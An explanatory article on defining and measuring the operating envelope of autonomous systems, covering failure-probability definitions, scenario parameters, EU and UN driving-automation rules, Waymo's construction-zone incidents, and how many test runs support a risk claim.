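# Measuring the operating envelope of autonomous systems

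## What is an operating envelope?

The operating envelope of an autonomous system is the set of conditions in which its probability of failure stays at or below an accepted limit. Autonomous systems are machines and programs that carry out a task without a person directing each step, such as self-driving cars, delivery drones, and software agents that repair code. Few work equally well in all conditions. A drone that lands reliably in a breeze may crash in a gale, and a software agent that completes ten-minute tasks may fail at most tasks that take a day. A single success rate does not show the conditions in which failure becomes more likely.

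The idea comes from aviation. An aircraft's flight envelope is a region on a chart, usually of airspeed against altitude or load factor (the lift on the wings divided by the aircraft's weight). On the altitude chart, the stalling speed forms the left edge and the service ceiling forms the top. During flight tests, engineers use the term for the part of the design's capability that pilots have already demonstrated. This sense is the closest to the one needed for autonomous systems. *Autonomous Advanced Aerial Mobility* (2023), a framework for self-flying aircraft, distinguishes the flight envelope, which is the maximum the design allows, from a narrower operating envelope in which an airline normally flies the aircraft. Navies draw similar charts of the winds in which a helicopter may land on a given ship.

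### The formal definition

An operating envelope belongs to one system, and its axes describe the task and environment that the system faces. *Algorithmic Robustness* (Jensen, LaMacchia and colleagues, 2023) divides any application into these three parts. In its example, an autonomous vehicle is the system, the user's destination is the task, and the roads, traffic and weather are the environment. To map an envelope, a tester holds the system fixed and varies the task and the environment. Changing the software creates a new system with its own envelope, and a system that learns during use may change while the tester is still mapping its envelope.

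A scenario parameter is a condition of the task or the surroundings that a tester can set, such as rainfall, the length of a route or the rate at which an agent's tools fail. All the combinations of values that the chosen parameters can take make up the scenario space. The Greek letter θ (theta) stands for one point in that space, for example rain of 12 mm an hour on a 3 km route with a 4 kg parcel. Let p(θ) be the probability that the system fails at θ, and let ε (epsilon) be the risk limit, the highest probability of failure accepted at any one condition. The operating envelope E is then

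E = { θ : p(θ) ≤ ε }

or, in words, every condition at which the probability of failure is no higher than the limit.

Katz, Corso and colleagues (2023) define a "safe set" in nearly the same way in *Efficient Determination of Safety Requirements for Perception Systems*. The parameters of a safe set describe a component of the system, such as a camera's field of view, whereas those of an operating envelope are things like weather or task length. In one example, a controller uses a camera to keep a simulated pendulum upright. The two parameters are the typical sizes of the camera's errors in angle and in speed. A run fails if the pendulum tilts 45 degrees or more, and the limit on the probability of failure is 0.1. They ran 10,000 simulations at each point on a 21-by-21 grid of parameter values, about 4.4 million in all.

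The function p(θ) is a probability because θ never specifies everything that affects the outcome. Two deliveries in the same rain on the same route will meet different pedestrians and sensor noise, so one may fail while the other succeeds. Testers cannot observe p(θ) directly, only the share of failures in a finite number of runs, so any envelope they publish is an estimate.

### Two robots with the same average

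Two systems can have the same average score but different operating envelopes. In an invented example, two delivery robots work in a city where 10 per cent of deliveries take place in heavy rain, meaning more than 20 mm an hour. Robot A fails in 3 per cent of deliveries whatever the weather. Robot B fails in 30 per cent of deliveries in heavy rain and never fails otherwise. Both robots fail in 3 per cent of deliveries overall, since for robot B 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.03.

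| | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate up to 20 mm/h | 3% | 0% |
| Failure rate above 20 mm/h | 3% | 30% |
| Average, heavy rain in 2% of deliveries | 3% | 0.6% |
| Average, heavy rain in 10% of deliveries | 3% | 3% |
| Average, heavy rain in 20% of deliveries | 3% | 6% |
| Envelope at ε = 5% | all rainfall | up to 20 mm/h |
| Envelope at ε = 1% | empty | up to 20 mm/h |

With a risk limit of 5 per cent, robot A may work in any weather and robot B in anything but heavy rain. With a limit of 1 per cent, robot A has no envelope, while robot B's is unchanged. An operator who delivers groceries might reasonably buy A, while one who delivers medicines might buy B and keep a van for days of heavy rain.

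If the operator moves both robots to a wetter city, where heavy rain falls during 20 per cent of deliveries, robot B's average failure rate doubles to 6 per cent. In a dry city it drops to 0.6 per cent. Robot B's envelope stays the same in both cities because it depends on how the robot performs in heavy rain, not on how often heavy rain falls. The average failure rate depends on both. It is the sum of w(θ) × p(θ) over all conditions, where w(θ) is the share of use that takes place at condition θ. Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) also separate these two factors in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*. They estimate the approach angles and distances at which a runway-detecting neural network misses the runway, and weight those failures by a separate model of how likely each approach is.

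If every condition met in use lies inside the envelope, the average failure rate cannot exceed ε. But the average can also be below ε when some conditions lie outside the envelope. Robot B, for example, has an average failure rate of 3 per cent, which is below a 5 per cent limit, but it fails in 30 per cent of deliveries in heavy rain.

Two careful testers can measure different accuracies for the same system if their samples contain different mixes of inputs. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, imagines an image classifier that recognises 95 per cent of cats and 85 per cent of dogs, sold with a promise of 90 per cent accuracy. A tester who picks 900 cats and 100 dogs measures 94 per cent, while one who picks 900 dogs and 100 cats measures 86 per cent. A sample in the proportions of Germany's pets (about three dogs to four cats) gives 90.7 per cent.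 With a risk limit of 10 per cent, cats would lie inside the classifier's envelope and dogs outside it for all three samples.

An envelope is independent of how often a condition occurs only if that condition is one of its parameters. Suppose that robot B has trouble in heavy rain only after dark, when it fails in 60 per cent of such deliveries. If half of the deliveries in heavy rain take place after dark, a tester who records only rainfall finds the 30 per cent failure rate in the table. In midsummer, when one in twenty takes place after dark, the same tester finds 3 per cent, which puts heavy rain inside the 5 per cent envelope although the robot has not changed. Making darkness a second parameter removes the problem, which is one reason why the choice of parameters matters so much.

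### Declared domain, measured envelope and exposure distribution

Makers of automated vehicles publish an operational design domain, which resembles an operating envelope. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, follows SAE J3016, the vehicle industry's standard on driving automation, in defining the domain as the conditions in which a system is "specifically designed to function". These can include restrictions on weather, place and time of day. The domain can differ from the envelope because it describes what a system was designed for, while the envelope describes how the system was found to perform. A robot may fail too often in conditions that its maker has declared, or work perfectly well in conditions that its maker left out.

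An autonomous system can be unsafe even within its declared domain. *Proceedings of the 3rd International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety* (2023) cites robotaxis that stopped on the road and over a city's streetcar tracks while inside theirs. Developers can use measurements to correct the declared domain. Guidance from the University of York on assuring autonomous systems says that if developers cannot demonstrate sufficient safety within the defined conditions, they may need to restrict those conditions further.

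Other sources use these terms loosely and with different meanings. The workshop proceedings treat "operational envelope" and operational design domain as synonyms. A concept paper from ASAM, a standards association for vehicle development, describes the domain as the environment in which a vehicle "can drive safely", which makes it a claim about how the vehicle performs rather than a statement of where it is meant to operate. Griffor, Wollman and Greer (2021), in *Automated Driving System Safety Measurement Part 1*, introduced an "operating envelope specification" at NIST, the US standards agency. NIST explains it as a structured description of the driving environment, meant to support calculations and tests of how a vehicle performs there. It is closer to a scenario space than to a set of conditions in which a vehicle has passed tests. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military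 Command and Control* (2026) extends the vocabulary to software, and suggests requiring testers to specify a bounded "mission and behavioral envelope" for an AI agent in the field. Testing is still needed to establish how the agent performs inside that envelope.

The exposure distribution, written w(θ) above, describes how often each condition occurs in actual use. A declared domain can include heavy rain without specifying whether it rains hard on two days a year or seventy. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* that European aviation guidance asks for test data that are both complete, meaning that they span the combinations of conditions in the domain, and representative, meaning that they follow the distribution prescribed for it. To find that distribution, they propose using the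 following sources, in order of preference: real-world data, data from representative simulations, an assumption with a physical basis, and expert knowledge or existing standards. If a developer has none of these, the parameter stays marked as undefined.

When tests are few, it is hard to make them both complete and representative. Of 1,000 deliveries drawn at random in the dry city, about 20 would take place in heavy rain, too few to learn much about how robot B performs in those conditions. A tester who wants to map the envelope will run many more deliveries in heavy rain, but the raw average over all the tests will then be wrong for the city. The tester can correct this by weighting the results for each condition by how often it occurs there. Wiesbrock's two testers could both have reported 90.7 per cent if they had weighted their results for cats and dogs by the true proportions.

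### The size of an envelope as a score

Buyers and regulators like single numbers, and the size of the envelope is a tempting one because a system that tolerates more conditions seems better. *Decision support for sustainable forest harvest planning using multi-scenario multiobjective robust optimization* (2024) scores harvest plans by a similar measure from 1963, the "domain criterion", which is the share of scenarios in which a plan meets a threshold the decision-maker sets.

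In *System-Level Analysis of Module Uncertainty Quantification in the Autonomy Pipeline*, Deglurkar, Shen and colleagues (2024) apply the idea to autonomous systems and define robustness as the size of the set of disturbances that a system tolerates. One of their systems is driving software that predicts the path of a nearby vehicle and plans around it. They added errors to the last recorded step of that vehicle's motion, from −5 to 5 in acceleration and from −π to π in steering rate, and laid a fine grid over this range of errors. A design's score is the share of grid points at which its average driving cost stays below a threshold, with 90 per cent confidence. An operating envelope is constructed the same way, except that its criterion is a probability of failure instead of an average cost.

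In Deglurkar and colleagues' results, the design with the lowest driving cost on undisturbed data had a tolerated set of size 0, so the score adds information that this cost doesn't provide. But the tolerated sets of two designs that favour keeping to the lane filled the whole rectangle. Both designs scored 1.0, so the score could not separate them, though a wider rectangle might have. When they judged the designs by a cost for safety alone, the same two scored 0.0.

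Robot B's score depends on the range and scale the tester chooses. At a limit of 5 per cent, its envelope runs from 0 to 20 mm of rain an hour. A tester who considers rain up to 50 mm gives it a score of 40 per cent. One who considers rain up to 100 mm gives it 20 per cent, and one who spaces the values logarithmically from 1 to 100 mm gives it 65 per cent. Changing millimetres to inches doesn't affect these scores, although it shrinks the raw size of the envelope from 20 to about 0.8. Scores also depend on the number of parameters. A system that tolerates 90 per cent of the range of each parameter independently scores 81 per cent with two parameters and 35 per cent with ten.

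Biologists met these difficulties earlier, when they began scoring gene networks by the volume of parameter space in which the network works. Pušnik, Mraz and colleagues (2019), in *Computational analysis of viable parameter regions in models of synthetic biological systems*, had to choose a range for every parameter before they could compute anything. Some of their ranges span four orders of magnitude, while another runs only from 1 to 5, and they left out extreme cases such as very long-lived proteins. Dayarian, Chaves and colleagues (2009), in *Shape, Size, and Robustness*, studied a network that patterns the fruit fly embryo and found that volume alone is not an adequate score, even when everyone accepts the ranges. If mutations move the parameters in small random steps, they carry the network out of a region that is narrow in some direction, or that consists of separate pieces, sooner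 than its volume would suggest. A drone whose envelope is wide in temperature but narrow in wind has the same problem, because a strong gust takes it outside the envelope.

Weighting each condition by the exposure distribution makes the score independent of units and ranges. The score becomes the share of actual use that falls inside the envelope. However rain is measured, robot B scores 90 per cent in the first city, 80 per cent in the wetter city and 98 per cent in the dry one. The score therefore changes with the climate, as the average failure rate did. It may be the right number for an operator in one city, but it describes the robot poorly for anyone who works elsewhere.

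If one system's envelope contains all of another's at the same risk limit, it is at least as large on any scale, so comparing the two requires no weights. Robot A's envelope contains robot B's at a limit of 5 per cent, but at 1 per cent A's is empty, so B's contains it. Often neither envelope contains the other, as when one drone copes better with wind and another with cold. Whoever ranks them then has to decide how much weight to give wind relative to cold.

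## Which conditions are varied, and what counts as success?

Before running tests, a tester has to choose which conditions to vary and which outcomes to count as failures. The chosen conditions are the axes of the envelope, and the definition of failure determines the event whose probability is p(θ).

### From a description to a test

Vehicle engineers describe test situations at three levels of detail. A functional scenario describes the situation in words. A logical scenario turns that description into parameters, each with a range, and a concrete scenario gives every parameter one value. A logical scenario is therefore a scenario space, and a concrete scenario is a point θ in it.

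The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which contains the EU's rules for approving fully automated vehicles, expects manufacturers to work through these levels. One of the events it lists is another vehicle cutting in. On a motorway, the three levels might look like this (the ranges are invented):

| Level | Motorway cut-in |
|---|---|
| Functional | A slower car moves from the next lane into the gap ahead of the automated vehicle |
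| Logical | Speed difference 10 to 60 km/h; time to collision 0.3 to 4 s; car visible for 0.5 to 3 s beforehand |
| Concrete | Speed difference 60 km/h; time to collision 1.64 s; car visible for 1 s beforehand |

The time to collision is how long the vehicles would take to touch if neither changed speed, calculated by dividing the gap between them by the difference in their speeds. In the concrete scenario, the gap is about 27 metres. In *Defining operating scenarios*, Hawkins describes a public collection of driving scenarios that works the same way. Testers can turn one scenario into many by changing variables such as speed and distance.

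The range tested for each parameter matters as much as the choice of parameters. A vehicle tested only at times to collision of 3 seconds or more may pass every test and still hit a car that cuts in at 2 seconds. The Commission wants manufacturers to support their assumptions with evidence, such as accident records and data collected during development. For critical scenarios, the ranges should cover all reasonably foreseeable values, including those not yet recorded in any database.

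For cut-ins, the Commission also sets a pass mark. The automated vehicle must avoid a collision if the time to collision, measured when the other vehicle is 30 cm into the lane, is above

t = v / (2β) + ρ + τ / 2

In this formula, v is the speed difference in metres per second, β is the automated vehicle's maximum deceleration (6 m/s² for most vehicles), ρ is the 0.1 seconds it needs to start braking, and τ is the 0.3 seconds it needs to reach full braking. Braking at a constant rate β uses up v²/(2β) metres of the gap, and dividing by v converts this distance into a time. The delay before the brakes act adds all of ρ, and their build-up to full force adds about half of τ. At a speed difference of 60 km/h this gives 1.39 + 0.10 + 0.15 = 1.64 seconds, and at 10 km/h it gives 0.48 seconds. For a bus with standing passengers the Commission assumes a deceleration of 2.4 m/s², which raises the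 limit at 60 km/h to 3.63 seconds, or a gap of about 60 metres. The rule covers only vehicles that were visible for at least 0.72 seconds before they cut in.

The formula describes the envelope that the Commission requires in this scenario. A vehicle's measured envelope may be larger or smaller. A collision below the limit does not by itself break the rule. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) sets a stricter rule for vehicles that park themselves, which travel at no more than 30 km/h and must avoid colliding with anything in their path.

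Testers only partly control the speed difference, because it also depends on how fast the automated vehicle drives. A vehicle that slows down beside a queue of traffic will rarely encounter a difference of 60 km/h. If testers fix the difference in advance, the results won't reflect the benefit of slowing down.

### How official schemes list conditions

A single cut-in needs a handful of parameters, but a full operational design domain needs many more. ISO 34503, an international standard from 2023, gives makers a common way to write them down. According to the summary in iTeh Standards' *Road Vehicles*, it specifies how to arrange operating conditions in a hierarchy and format the resulting definition. A hierarchy lets a maker start with a broad heading such as precipitation and divide it into rain and snow if the difference matters. The standard applies mainly to vehicles at levels 3 and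 4 of the industry's automation scale, which drive themselves only in certain conditions. A level 5 vehicle's domain would have no limits.

The EU rules divide a domain into scenery, environmental conditions, dynamic elements such as traffic, and operational constraints. They also list conditions that a vehicle must recognise for itself, including rain and snow, time of day, light, fog, lane markings and type of road. Road works are instead in a separate list of objects and events that the vehicle must respond to, so a scenario space built only from the list of conditions would omit them.

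Conditions also depend on one another. Snow falls at low temperatures, so a grid that varies every parameter independently will contain combinations that never occur. WMG's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a proposal for the UN's rules on automated driving, would extend the wording on such dependencies to cover particular values as well as the conditions themselves.

Governments adopted the UN rules in June 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls them the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. They include UN Regulation No. 185, which a forum of the UN commission UNECE adopted (UNECE, 2026). According to a session report in UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the co-chair of the drafting group explained that the rules rely less on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria than on the manufacturer's safety management,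 its safety case (a structured argument backed by evidence) and monitoring of vehicles in use. Manufacturers therefore have more room to choose the conditions and the success test than under the EU's cut-in formula, so the quality of those choices matters more.

NIST intends its operating envelope specification for use on the road as well as in tests. It expects infrastructure designers, and the owners and operators of automated vehicles, to use the specification to judge whether conditions are suitable. It also expects remote operators to use the specification's data while they assist vehicles. The vehicle would need the same information to respond safely to its surroundings. In a later report, NIST combined detailed specifications of vehicle behaviour with performance metrics and scenario-based tests, some in simulation.

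An earlier NIST framework covers unmanned vehicles on land, at sea and in the air. *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (Huang, Messina and Albus, 2007) describes a vehicle's capability along three axes: mission complexity, environmental complexity, and independence from human help. The working group renamed its central concept from "levels of autonomy" to "contextual autonomous capability". The axes overlap, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge, so a tester cannot always vary one without changing another.

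People listing conditions such as weather and road type can easily forget to include how much human help the system receives. A robot that succeeds because an operator intervenes every ten minutes has a different operating envelope from one that works alone. The European Commission requires manufacturers whose vehicles depend on remote capabilities to include failures of those capabilities in their scenarios.

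### Safe runs and successful runs

A tester can score a cut-in as a pass or a fail, depending on whether the vehicles touch, or record a margin such as the smallest gap between them. The margin carries more information because it distinguishes a near miss from a wide gap, both of which count as passes. At a speed difference of 60 km/h and a time to collision of 1.64 seconds, a vehicle that brakes as the Commission assumes comes within a few centimetres of the other car. With a time to collision of 3 seconds, the same vehicle keeps a gap of nearly 23 metres. If it starts to brake a tenth of a second later in the 1.64-second case, it hits the other car at about 16 km/h.

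The tester still has to decide how small a margin is acceptable. Requiring a gap of 2 metres raises the shortest time to collision this vehicle can handle from 1.64 to 1.76 seconds, which shrinks its envelope. Requirements can also conflict. For example, harder braking leaves a larger gap but may throw standing passengers to the floor. Testers can combine several margins into one number with a cost function or a tree of scores.

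A run can be safe and still fail at its task. Robot B, the delivery robot that fails in 30 of every 100 deliveries in heavy rain, might park and wait for help in 26 of those cases and hit something in the other 4. If the limit is 5 per cent, heavy rain lies inside the envelope when the operator counts only collisions (4 per cent) but outside it when the operator counts all undelivered parcels (30 per cent). Counting only collisions would also give the largest possible envelope to a robot that never left its depot, even though it would deliver nothing.

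*Waymo, newly unleashed on freeways, causes chaos on 101 ramp* (San Francisco Standard, 2024) describes a stop of this kind. A driverless car from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, was returning to its depot when it came to a closed road. The only other route was a freeway, and at the time Waymo used freeways in the area only with a human driver. According to Waymo, the car pulled over out of the traffic lane, in an area blocked by cones. Other cars, including five more Waymos, followed it into the closure and jammed a freeway ramp. Waymo said all lanes were clear within 30 minutes. The first car's stop may have been safe on its own, but six Waymos in the same place caused a problem that a test with one car would not have shown.

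Under European rules, a vehicle that reaches the edge of its declared domain must bring itself to a "minimal risk condition", a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. The 2026 amendment on parking distinguishes this outcome from a completed trip, which ends in a parking space or at a handover point. Stopping can itself be dangerous, for instance in a live traffic lane. Commenting on the UN rules before their adoption, the engineers' association SAE noted in *ADS* (2026) that manufacturers would not have to report a vehicle that reached its minimal risk condition in an unsafe place.

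Whether a safe abort counts as a failure depends on the claim the tester wants to support. If a delivery robot stops somewhere safe before delivering its parcel, the run is a failure for the claim that the robot delivers parcels, but a success for the claim that it does no harm. A tester who records completed runs, safe stops and harmful outcomes separately can draw both the delivery envelope and the safety envelope from the same tests.

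The final outcome also does not always show how the system reached it. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* notes that software agents may reach the right result after an unsafe action or an invalid use of a tool. Similarly, a robotaxi might drive through a construction site without crashing and deliver its passenger on time, but few people would call that run a success.

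### Parameters missing from the list

The main weakness of a measured envelope is that a condition may affect the system without appearing among the parameters. If z stands for such a condition, the failure rate that a tester measures at θ is an average over its values:

p(θ) = Σ w(z | θ) × p(θ, z)

where w(z | θ) is the share of runs at θ that take place under each value of z. Robot B's trouble after dark was an example. Running more tests does not solve the problem, since it only gives a more precise estimate of the same average. If every test takes place in daylight, the results contain no information about the dark at all.

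Road grip could be the missing condition in the cut-in scenario. The Commission's limits apply whatever the weather, but on packed snow a vehicle might manage a deceleration of only 3 m/s². At a speed difference of 60 km/h, it would need a time to collision of 3.03 seconds instead of 1.64 to avoid a crash. A vehicle that passes the test at 2 seconds on a dry track would hit the other car on snow, and a map with only speed difference and time to collision on its axes would not show why.

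Listing every condition that a system might meet is probably impossible. In *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems*, Osborne and Hawkins consider recording every object down to its colour and texture, but many of these details would have no effect on safety. They prefer to start with broad headings and add detail only when a safety analysis shows a need for it. Under moisture, one of their examples, rain may matter less than water on the floor or an obscured camera lens, and analysts may not know which to include until the designers have chosen the camera and tyres. Starting with broad headings keeps the list manageable, but it relies on the analysts to notice when a heading is too broad.

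Some conditions are unknown to everyone at the design stage. In *Safe AI*, Rueß and Burton (2022) call the resulting gaps in a specification "ontological uncertainty" and add that surroundings can also change after the design is finished. Hawkins recommends checking the list of scenarios against data from vehicles in use. This can reveal an omission only after a vehicle has met the missing condition.

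### Waymo and the construction zones

Autonomous systems can also have trouble in well-known conditions. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* reports that three of the cars drove into a construction zone on 5 November, and that another tried to get past highway patrol cars holding back traffic the next day. The DMV called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered zones where people were working, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo said the construction zone encounters involved no injuries or collisions. It also suspended driverless freeway service in other states.

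Waymo had known about the problem for months. It paused freeway rides in May, and in June it recalled nearly 3,900 cars whose software had failed to recognise ramp closures and construction zones. The DMV noted that the November incidents happened after Waymo had taken corrective action. Work zones were also on official lists of what an automated vehicle should handle, including the EU's and an older one from NHTSA, the US road safety agency. In October, NHTSA (2026) named them again as a possible chapter of its planned guidance. Waymo may still have tested construction zones, but not the layouts that caused trouble, or the cars may have failed in conditions that the company had already tested and believed they could now handle.

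Waymo's safety record looks very different when averaged over all its driving. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars cause few significant injuries and that the company claims its technology is safer than human drivers. The newspaper also found in federal data that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling, even though accidents involving its cars in Los Angeles had tripled in a year as the fleet grew.

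Both the company's claim and the DMV's finding can be true. A crash rate per mile is an average weighted by where the cars drove, so a condition that accounts for few miles hardly affects it. Suppose, with invented figures, that human drivers have one injury crash per million miles and driverless cars have 0.2. If one mile in a thousand ran through a construction zone, and the driverless cars crashed there at ten times the human rate, their overall rate would rise only to about 0.21, still 79 per cent below the human rate. The crash rate also leaves out cases where a car drives into a closure without hitting anything, which the DMV counted as a failure.

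The DMV removed all freeways from the permitted domain of Waymo's cars but left surface streets. Banning only construction zones would have done little if the cars could not reliably recognise them. Excluding a condition from a declared domain works only if the system can detect that condition in time to stay out. The European Commission requires this, and expects a vehicle to anticipate when it is about to leave its domain. The DMV will consider lifting the freeway ban once Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

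### Missions with an opponent

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* argues that developers of driving systems can list most of their operating conditions in advance, such as weather, road class and speed, but that the conditions in which commanders direct forces are hard to list because an enemy contests the environment. An enemy who learns which conditions an AI agent handles badly can try to create them. How often the agent meets each condition then depends on its own weaknesses, and a rare condition may suddenly become common.

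Agents also choose some of their own inputs, so a tester can fix the scenario and the available tools but not everything the agent will retrieve with them. Broad categories can hide the parameter that matters. In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, an agent proposes to move a maintenance unit and, separately, to reassign the unit protecting the main force an hour before that force goes into action. A tester who puts both proposals in the category "unit reassignment" and examines only the first will miss the danger in the second, which depends on the unit's role and the timing.

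The difference from roads is one of degree, since Hawkins considers an exhaustive list impossible for public roads too. Under the military paper's approach, testers can still specify a bounded mission by stating the agent's role, such as advising or planning, and the context in which it may act. They can then sample from that space and claim coverage of it alone. For example, an army might let an agent propose supply routes for one brigade but give it no authority over combat units.

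These limits are useful because the army controls them, while it does not control the enemy. But they restrict what the agent may do more than what may happen to it. An opponent can still jam the brigade's radios or plant false reports about its roads, so the tests need to include jamming and false reports. The paper leaves for future work how to adapt methods from civilian industries to generate such adversarial tests from a declared envelope.

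## How many runs show that the risk is acceptable?

Robot B, the delivery robot that has trouble in heavy rain, never fails in light rain. A tester who doesn't know this has to run it many times in light rain and count the failures. If its probability of failure were ε and the runs were independent, the probability of n successes in a row would be (1 − ε)^n. With ε at 10 per cent, ten successes in a row would happen 35 per cent of the time, so they are weak evidence that the risk is below 10 per cent. Twenty-nine in a row would happen less than 5 per cent of the time.

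Testers usually want 95 per cent confidence, which means that a system whose failure rate is at the limit or above would pass the test at most 5 per cent of the time. For a test that allows no failures, this gives

(1 − ε)^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − ε)

or roughly 3/ε. The test takes 29 runs for a limit of 10 per cent, 299 for 1 per cent and 2,995 for 0.1 per cent.

After a failure, the tester needs an exact binomial, or Clopper-Pearson, bound. This is the failure rate at which there would be a 5 per cent chance of seeing the observed number of failures or fewer. With no failures, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is the formula above rearranged. One failure in 299 runs gives a bound of 1.6 per cent, too high for a limit of 1 per cent. *Minimum Sufficient Communication for Independent Behaviour Tree Robot Teams* (2026) uses such bounds to compare ways for robots to share information.

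| Failures seen | Runs needed, ε = 10% | Runs needed, ε = 1% | Runs needed, ε = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 46 | 473 | 4,742 |
| 2 | 61 | 628 | 6,294 |

Allowing no failures keeps the test short, but good systems will often fail it. A robot that fails in 0.1 per cent of runs is well within a limit of 1 per cent, yet it has a 26 per cent chance of at least one failure in 299 runs. If the tester plans 473 runs and allows one failure, the same robot has a 92 per cent chance of passing.

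### Stopping early and adding runs

The tester has to choose between these plans in advance. Suppose a tester sees one failure in 299 runs, carries on to 473 and uses the second row of the table. A robot that fails in 1 per cent of runs then has two chances to pass, and its probability of passing rises from 5 to 7.6 per cent. Extending the test again, to 628 runs, raises it to 9.3 per cent. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, warn that adding trials to a finished fixed-size test is "p-hacking". They put the usual number of trials for comparing robot policies at 10 to 60 per setting. Sixty runs without a failure support an upper limit of 4.9 per cent on the failure rate, and ten support a limit of only 26 per cent.

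Sequential tests let the tester look at the results after every run. Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, explain one kind as a series of bets. In a version that tests a risk limit, the tester starts with €1 and bets before each run that the robot will succeed, at odds that would be fair if its failure rate were exactly at the limit. If the true rate is at or above the limit, the tester cannot expect to profit, and the probability that the money ever reaches €20 is at most 1 in 20. The tester can therefore stop as soon as the money reaches €20 and claim with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below the limit.

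With a limit of 1 per cent, a tester who stakes everything each time multiplies the money by 1/0.99 with every success. The money reaches €20 after 299 successes, the same number as in the fixed test, but a single failure loses all of it. A tester who stakes half needs 595 successes to reach €20 but can continue after a failure. Each failure halves the money, and recovering takes about 138 more successes.

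When failures are rare, the number of runs needed depends heavily on the method. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), a paper on interpreting neural networks, divides the allowed 5 per cent chance of error among all possible checks of the data, with less for each later check. Its bound is valid at every check but does not adjust for how little the results vary when nearly every run succeeds. For a failure-rate limit of 1 per cent, this method would need about 139,000 runs without a failure.

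Chen and Weng use many simulators to help choose their stakes. Only real runs change the money, so a poor simulator can lead to wasted bets but cannot invalidate the result. Their confidence intervals were on average 52 per cent narrower than those of other methods, and 32 per cent narrower with 30 real runs or fewer. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) uses paired real and simulated runs to correct the simulator's bias, and saves 20 to 25 per cent of hardware trials. Both methods estimate a robot's average performance over a mix of conditions, so neither produces a map of the operating envelope by itself.

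Other sequential tests compare two robots. One by Snyder, Hancock and colleagues needed up to 32 per cent fewer trials than earlier methods. The test in *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) gives partial credit for unfinished tasks and needed up to 70 per cent fewer trials than fixed-size tests. Partial credit helps show which robot is better, but the better robot may still fail too often to meet the risk limit.

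### The price of a whole map

Testing 2,880 wind conditions with 299 runs each takes 861,120 runs. If every run takes a minute, one drone would have to fly for 598 days without a break. The 95 per cent confidence also applies only to each condition separately. If the drone failed in just over 1 per cent of runs everywhere, about 140 conditions would pass by luck.

For the confidence to cover all cells at once, the tester can divide the 5 per cent equally among them, a method called the Bonferroni correction. The allowed probability of wrongly passing each cell is then 0.05/2,880, or 1 in 57,600, and the formula gives 1,091 runs per cell, or 3,142,080 in total. The correction works even if results in different cells are related, because the probability of at least one error cannot exceed the sum of the separate probabilities.

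The allowance for each cell is 2,880 times smaller, yet the number of runs grows less than fourfold. The greater difficulty is getting through 1,091 runs without a failure. A drone that fails in 0.1 per cent of runs everywhere would pass in only about a third of the cells, although its risk is a tenth of the limit. Allowing some failures would fix this but would require still more runs.

### Assumptions that reduce the number of runs

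The tester can avoid most of these runs by assuming that risk never falls as the wind gets stronger. A pass at 12 metres per second then covers all lower speeds. Suppose the grid has ten wind speeds for each of 288 combinations of other conditions. To confirm a claimed maximum wind speed, the tester needs to test only that speed in each combination, which cuts 861,120 runs to 86,112. If the maximum is unknown, repeatedly halving the range finds it in at most four tests per combination instead of ten, though each extra test is another chance to wrongly pass a speed at which the risk is unacceptable.

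The assumption can fail in calm air. A drone that descends straight down may sink into its own downwash, which a light wind would blow away. A tester who assumed that calm air is safest would have skipped the tests that could reveal this.

Another common assumption is smoothness, meaning that neighbouring conditions have similar failure rates. If the rate changes by at most half a percentage point between neighbouring cells, showing that one cell's rate is at most 0.5 per cent also shows that its neighbours' rates are at most 1 per cent. With two parameters, the 598 runs needed to show 0.5 per cent in one cell therefore also cover its four nearest neighbours. Testing all five cells separately against the 1 per cent limit would take 1,495 runs. Surrogate models, which predict results in untested conditions from completed runs, usually depend on some form of smoothness.

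The smoothness assumption fails at a performance boundary, where a small change in conditions causes a large change in outcome. A drone might hold its position in one wind and lose control in a slightly stronger one because its motors have reached full power. A map based on runs in the weaker wind would then show the stronger wind as safe, even though the drone was never tested in it. The edge of an envelope often lies at such a boundary, so the assumption is least reliable near the edge the tester is trying to find.

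Merging cells also saves runs, but it hides differences just as leaving out a parameter does. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, analysed an experimental system that uses a camera to keep aircraft on the centreline of a taxiway. Over two stretches of taxiing, they calculated an error probability of 3 per cent in bright light and 55 per cent in the dark. When they pooled the images from both lighting conditions, they got 31 per cent.

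### Repeating the same task

The run counts above also assume that every run is a fresh draw from the conditions in a cell. Suppose a robot always succeeds at 80 per cent of addresses and fails half the time at the rest, so it fails in 10 per cent of deliveries overall. If the tester picks a new address at random for each run, the robot has less than a 5 per cent chance of completing 29 deliveries without a failure. If the tester picks one address at random and delivers there 29 times, the chance is 80 per cent.

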